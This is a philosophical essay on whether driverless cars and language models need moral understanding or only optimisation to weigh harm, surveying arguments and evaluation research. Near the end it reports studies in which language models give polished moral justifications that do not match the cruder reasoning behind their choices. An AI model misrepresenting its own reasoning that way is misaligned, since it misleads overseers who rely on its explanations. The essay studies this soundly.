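If a patient dies because a driverless car blocked the ambulance, the family may sue the company, but nobody would sue the car. One common explanation is that the car did not understand what it was doing. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong and being able to apply those reasons to new cases. A planner seems to do something simpler called optimisation, which means choosing the option that scores best on a given measure.

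Philosophers disagree about whether optimisation is enough, partly because "a machine needs understanding" can mean four different things:

- **Right act:** a machine without understanding can't do the right thing.
- **Reliability:** it can't keep doing the right thing in cases nobody foresaw.
- **Credit:** it deserves no moral praise when it does the right thing.
- **Responsibility:** it can't be to blame when it does the wrong thing.

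The claim that doing the right thing requires understanding is false as it stands, as the example of the car that drives off at any waving arm showed. An empty car that rolled out of an ambulance's way because its brakes had failed would also do the right thing. The other claims are more plausible, but an argument for one often doesn't support the others. A city deciding whether to let the cars in mostly needs to know how reliable they are.

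### Can anyone write morality down?

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could turn a decent adult's moral outlook into a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the rules, cases would arise in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. A drained fire hose is such a case for a rule against crossing hoses. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this idea against autonomous weapons, and their argument would apply equally to cars:

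1. A machine follows instructions, so it can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

They meant this to hold for every future machine, however advanced.

The premise that nobody can write morality down has wide support. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought all of morality rested on one principle, held that practical rules of conduct always have exceptions. The premise about instructions is weaker, because a learned design doesn't need moral rules. The network that Goel and colleagues trained on Moral Machine answers received scenarios and people's choices, but no rule about whom to spare. Its program consists of instructions for multiplying numbers, not for judging what is right. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) similarly replies that if the problem is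 codifiability, it lies in how people program machines.

Recent developments also count against the premise. Zhu and Lazar (2026) write in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers long expected to have to program a moral theory into a machine or infer values from people's choices, but that training on vast amounts of text, followed by human feedback, turned out to produce at least some moral reasoning.

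Even if both premises were true, the argument would not show how often a machine makes mistakes. A rule-based car will sometimes apply a rule where it shouldn't, but people also misjudge emergencies, and only a comparison of error rates could show which is more reliable. A conclusion about credit or responsibility would require a further premise, that both depend on moral judgement. That premise is plausible, but Purves and his co-authors defended it with a separate argument.

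### Acting for the right reasons

That argument is well known enough to have drawn several replies, including *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever makes a life-and-death decision should make it for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one has to take something as a reason, for example by believing that it counts in favour of the act.
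3. Machines don't take anything as a reason.
4. So there is something wrong with leaving such decisions to a machine, even one that decides as well as a person.

Purves and his co-authors compared the machine to a psychopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war perfectly but is unmoved by the reasons behind them. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such people on purpose, even if they never committed a war crime.

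The argument supports the claim about credit but not the claims about the right act or reliability, because it assumes that the machine decides as well as a person. Suppose two drivers clear the way for an ambulance, one because the patient needs help and the other because he is being filmed. The patient arrives at the same time in both cases, but we think better of the first driver.

Semler disputes the premise that machines don't take anything as a reason. On the most common theories, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its role in producing behaviour. If a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, Semler sees no ground for denying that it acted for a moral reason. It does not follow that any present system has beliefs and desires in this sense.

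People also often act for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The same applies to traffic. A driver might refuse to make way because he is angry at the police or late for work. A planner doesn't get angry, although its makers might give too much weight to its passenger's time.

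Purves and his co-authors noticed that most people dislike autonomous weapons but welcome driverless cars, and they hoped their objection would explain the difference. It explains only part of it, because a car at an emergency scene may also decide who gets hurt. They accepted, however, that better results could outweigh the objection, and a patient in an ambulance has good reason to agree. If human drivers obstructed ambulances in 3% of encounters and driverless cars in 1% (both figures are invented), preferring human drivers because they can act for reasons would delay 200 more patients over 10,000 encounters.

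### Understanding as a set of abilities

Taking someone's word on a moral question can seem odd in a way that trusting a weather forecast doesn't. Hills (2013) discusses several explanations in *Moral Testimony*, including that people should use their own moral understanding to make moral judgements. A planner with a large penalty for crossing hoses resembles a person who has taken a moral verdict on trust, because it avoids the hoses without representing the reason for avoiding them.

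In earlier work, Hills described understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities. The following table applies them to an invented case in which the verdict is that driving over a hose is wrong and the reason is that a crew needs the water.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A firefighter explains why the hose matters, and the listener follows |
| Explain it in one's own words | "The crew inside could lose its water" |
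| Draw the conclusion from the reason | On learning that a crew needs the water, conclude that driving over the hose is wrong |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | On learning that a cable powers a rescue team's lights, conclude that driving over the cable is wrong |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | On hearing that driving over the hose is wrong, give the reason |
| Give the reason for a similar conclusion | On hearing that driving over the cable is wrong, give the reason |

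A planner that only has a penalty for hoses has none of these abilities. A good language model can probably do all six in writing, at least for cases as simple as this one. On this account, a machine's moral understanding depends largely on what it can do, and machines can have it to different degrees.

This is the best support so far for the claim about reliability, because a car that can reason from the hose to the cable will cope with more new cases than one that can't. But the support comes partly from the definition. If understanding *includes* drawing the right conclusion in similar cases, a machine that lacks it will do worse in them. We need to know whether a machine could have that one ability without the others, and it seems that it could. For example, a car could stay off the cable for the right reason without being able to explain why.

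Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks Hills's account is too narrow. For Sliwa, moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and some people have it without being able to put it into words. An experienced firefighter may see at once that a car mustn't stop in a certain spot but struggle to say why. A machine could therefore qualify more easily in one respect, since it wouldn't need to explain anything. But Sliwa also stresses first-hand experience, which a car may not have.

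### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes experience a requirement. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and Véliz regards algorithms as something similar. The main argument has three premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to recognise other people's moral claims and be accountable for how it treats them.
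2. That requires some sense of what pain and pleasure feel like.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.

It follows that algorithms aren't moral agents. Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. The robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so the person's struggle is only an instruction to it, not a *reason* to help. In the same way, the car would treat the patient's need as an item on a list with a number assigned to it.

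This is mainly an argument about credit and responsibility. But Véliz also predicts that no machine without feelings will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them, which would make Moor's explicit and full ethical agents a single category. That prediction is about reliability, so evidence can count against it. Language models already identify most of the considerations that philosophers list, though nobody has shown that they feel anything. They do worse when traffic rules conflict, but extra training narrowed that gap, which suggests that a lack of feeling wasn't the cause.

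Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That was a fair description of most software then. Today someone can tell a language model that the hose is empty and the crew has finished, and the model may well change its recommendation. Véliz could answer that the explanation is just more input, and that the model doesn't feel the force of the reason. But the argument would then depend entirely on the premise that moral agents need feelings.

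Semler rejects that premise, arguing that we can know that pain is bad for others, how it affects them and what causes it without feeling it ourselves. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand that causing it is wrong. Véliz requires only some basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain. Semler asks what this acquaintance adds for an agent that already has all the other knowledge, and argues that anyone who requires it has to explain why. Semler concedes that no existing thing has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such understanding is possible is partly speculative.

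Empathy raises a similar question. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack empathy. Semler separates representing another person's feelings from sharing them, and thinks an agent could manage with the first. That seems right, at least for the decision in the street scene, which depends on how much a minute's delay would hurt the patient. A driver who had once survived a cardiac arrest would have a more vivid sense of the danger but wouldn't estimate the harm more accurately.

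### Remorse and responsibility

Robert Sparrow, whose argument about autonomous weapons came up earlier, raises a different objection in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). He asks us to imagine Adam, whose father is in a coma. If doctors stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. Adam types the details into an app that gives the same advice as a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage.

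Nobody minds Brian's app, but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but Adam's decision remains his own, and so does any remorse he feels. Good moral advice also depends on who gives it, because the adviser's life gives it weight. A machine has no such life and can't feel remorse, so no decision is its own in this sense.

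Sparrow doesn't deny that machines can act better or worse in morally charged situations, but he concludes that all the ethics in such cases comes from the people who design and use the machines. His argument is therefore about credit and responsibility, and it leaves open how reliable a car could be. It also fits a decision at a hospital bedside better than one at a red light. Adam has time to think and knows his father, whereas the patient in the ambulance could need the same thing from a stranger's car no matter who owned it.

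At a car company, the person who sets the planner's weights is the one who resembles Adam. If that person copied those weights from a survey or a language model without further thought, Sparrow would say they had not taken the decision seriously.

Véliz worries that calling algorithms moral agents will let such people escape responsibility. Punishing a robot would be "mere staging", because it values nothing it could lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more favourable to the idea, arguing that since military robots will sometimes err, useful ones should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. A similar ability would be useful in a car, which could treat an officer's shouting as evidence that it had misread the scene. This would make the car easier to correct, but it would not make it responsible, and the victims would still need somebody to answer to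 them.

Understanding therefore seems necessary for a machine to be responsible. But this is no reason to keep a car off the road, because we can hold the company responsible instead.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew the line in another place. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished reckoning, which is skilled calculation, from judgement, which is thought that is committed to the world it is about. In outline, he argued that:

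1. Good judgement requires treating one's picture of the world as something that could be wrong, and caring whether it is.
2. AI systems work with representations, and it is people who care whether these fit the world.
3. So AI systems reckon but don't judge.

The Cruise crash shows what he had in mind. The software's picture contained no person under the car, so the car pulled over. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer see her would realise that she had to be somewhere, and would distrust a picture that didn't include her.

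This argument concerns reliability as well as credit, so it is more relevant to engineers than most of the arguments here. Engineers can provide some of what Smith wanted through rules, such as the one suggested earlier that a car stays still while a person it has just hit may still be there. Such rules work for mismatches that somebody anticipated. Smith would add that the engineers are the ones who care about the truth in that case, and that they can't anticipate everything. His practical worry was that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they'd rely on it where they need judgement.

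### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent doesn't need a mind, a position they called "mind-less morality". On their view, an agent has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside trigger, and adapt how it behaves. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They also held that an agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has the right intentions.

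A driverless car could meet this standard. Véliz objects that we can't identify something as a moral agent unless we can also judge it responsible. Much of this dispute is about words, since Floridi and Sanders don't say that a mindless agent is to blame for anything. Their terms let people say that a car's behaviour was bad, and that someone should change it or take the car off the road, before settling whose fault it was. But Floridi and Sanders give no evidence about how reliably a mindless system would behave.

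A driver who hears a siren usually pulls over without thinking about the patient, and a firefighter under pressure relies on drills. Semler mentions that people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. If we required a fresh act of understanding each time, a lot of good human driving wouldn't count as weighing harm.

Defenders of understanding can reply that people who have these habits could explain them, and learned them from others who knew what they were for. More importantly, people can break a habit when it doesn't fit. A driver who always pulls to the right won't do so if a stretcher is there. A self-driving car's designers may understand the reasons for its habits and train the software to follow them, but they aren't present when a habit goes wrong. The car must then either detect the problem itself or have a person who can step in quickly, and the school bus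 in Austin showed how relying on a person can fail.

### A poor measure or a lack of understanding?

A system that optimises a measure will pursue it even where the measure leaves out something important. Véliz gives the example of a programmer who wants an algorithm not to make people suffer and tells it not to make them frown or cry. The algorithm would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the algorithm would still be pursuing a stand-in for what matters and would go wrong in the next case nobody had thought of. The injury formula that counted STAY as harmless had the same kind of gap.

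In a hypothetical case, police have closed a road after a crash and are keeping a stretch clear for an air ambulance to land. A driverless car inside the closure is searching for a place to pull over. Its measure of harm includes collisions, interference with hoses and ladders, and delays to ambulances on the road. The empty stretch scores very well because there is nobody to hit and no road vehicle needs to get past. The car parks there and prevents the helicopter from landing.

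An engineer would call this a poor measure and add landing areas to it. A philosopher might say that the car didn't understand why crews keep space clear. Both are accurate, and which is more useful depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the problem. If the designers knew about air ambulances and forgot to include them, the car needs only a corrected measure. But designers can't list every use that a rescue crew might have for an empty piece of road.

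They could use a broader measure, such as "don't get in the responders' way". This covers the helicopter, but the software then has to work out whether an empty stretch of road is in the responders' way by connecting the police cordon, the empty space and the seriousness of the crash, much as a person would connect the cable with the hose. The broader the measure, the more the optimiser needs something like Hills's ability to reason about similar cases just to calculate its score.

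Optimisation and understanding are not really alternatives. A system needs little understanding to optimise a narrow measure of harm, but such a measure fails when the situation changes. A broader measure fails less often only if the system can recognise what matters in a new situation. This supports a modest version of the claim that weighing harm reliably requires understanding, where understanding means the ability to use reasons, not the capacity to feel.

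A system can also understand harm but lack the right measure for weighing it. Véliz cites the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, and points to psychopaths who can discuss moral arguments without caring about them. A car could correctly infer that a helicopter needs the space and park there anyway, because its measure gives more weight to getting off the road quickly.

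### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by having someone question both it and a person in writing. The machine passes if the questioner can't tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version in which the conversation would be about morality. This version avoids the need to agree on a moral theory, but it rewards machines for talking well.

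They therefore described another version, in which the judge reads about what a person and a machine actually did, without clues to their identity. But a machine might give itself away by behaving better than people do. In a third version, the judge has to say which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. Allen and his co-authors saw that even this might be too easy, because people often behave badly and we may want to hold machines to a higher standard. For example, five human drivers drove past the stopped school bus in Austin, so the Waymo that did the same would have passed this test.

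In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that a test based on imitation rewards deception, can let poor reasoning through, and may accept worse behaviour than the machine is capable of. They proposed verification instead, with designers building systems whose reasoning is open to inspection and reliably indicates how the system will act.

Their objection is stronger now that language models imitate moral talk so well, but their alternative has become harder to carry out. Dennis and colleagues could verify the aircraft program Ethan because it had a few dozen states and explicit rules, and nobody can check a large neural network that way.

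Neither approach can settle every claim about understanding. A philosophical zombie has no feelings but behaves exactly like a person, so it would pass any test of behaviour. If moral credit requires feelings, as Véliz thinks, no moral Turing test could show that a machine deserves it. Tests can still provide evidence about a machine's reliability.

### Evidence from new cases

To find out whether a car responds to reasons or only to appearances, one can change them separately. Semler treats it as part of being responsive to reasons that an agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. For the hose, that suggests two kinds of paired test:

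- **Same reason, different appearance:** a fire hose, and a cable that powers the rescue team's lights. The car should keep off both.
- **Same appearance, different reason:** a hose with a crew depending on it, and an identical one that the crew has finished with and is waving cars across. The car should treat them differently.

A car with only a penalty for hoses would fail both tests. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* calls for adversarial tests as well as tests meant to confirm that a model is competent, and using these two tests is one way to act on it.

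Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training, and all but one scored the model's verdicts. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that standard tests may spare the model much of the moral reasoning, because they point out in advance what matters.

If a car failed 1% of such pairs, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. So a perfect score on 300 pairs would be fairly strong evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, as long as the pairs resemble what it meets on the street. It would be much weaker evidence of how the car would handle the air ambulance if the test didn't include one. To be confident about cases unlike any in the test, we'd need to know how the car reached its answers.

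The most optimistic recent evidence about language models comes from Zhu and Lazar. They thought it unfair to mark models' answers against the philosophers' lists of criteria in *MoReBench*, because nobody fits every consideration into one answer. So they asked the models to write such lists too. The lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' lists. On 100 cases, the philosophers also left out more than twice as many points from 11 models' lists as the models left out from the philosophers' lists.

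This shows that the models know a lot about what matters morally, but it is weaker evidence that they can use that knowledge. A model with only three billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, even though its ordinary answers scored 54%. Perhaps even small models have most of the relevant knowledge, or perhaps a long list of criteria is easy to write and bound to cover most of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer, and a car must also act on that answer.

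Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. That would be a serious fault at an emergency scene, where many distressing details don't affect where a car should go.

### Evidence from inside a model

One could also look at how a model produces its answer, but asking the model isn't enough. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 language models and compared some of them with what the models chose to do. Some models gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much cruder reasoning. All 13 were also far more uniform from one dilemma to the next than people are. The paper suggests that the models may be engaged in "moral ventriloquism", having learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without doing it.

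Researchers can examine a model's internal activity directly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple methods could read moral categories from the middle layers of language models, although nobody had trained the models to represent them. So the models represent something that corresponds to moral concepts, but the paper also describes these representations as sometimes brittle and biased. In some studies, models' concrete judgements didn't match the principles they endorsed, and their justifications changed with the apparent identity of the person asking.

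Finding a concept inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Goel and colleagues tested this on their small Moral Machine network. From 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of it, they could tell with about 95% accuracy which group the network's moral weights favoured. They then switched those neurons off. If the network had depended on them, its choices should have changed a great deal, but their agreement with the weights fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.7%, so switching off the neurons removed only about 8% of the network's improvement over that baseline.

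The same kind of experiment would be more informative than any explanation a car could give. Researchers could look for the internal activity that represents whether somebody depends on the hose, change it without changing the camera images, and see whether the car takes a different path. If the car still avoided the hose after that change, it was probably responding to what the hose looked like.
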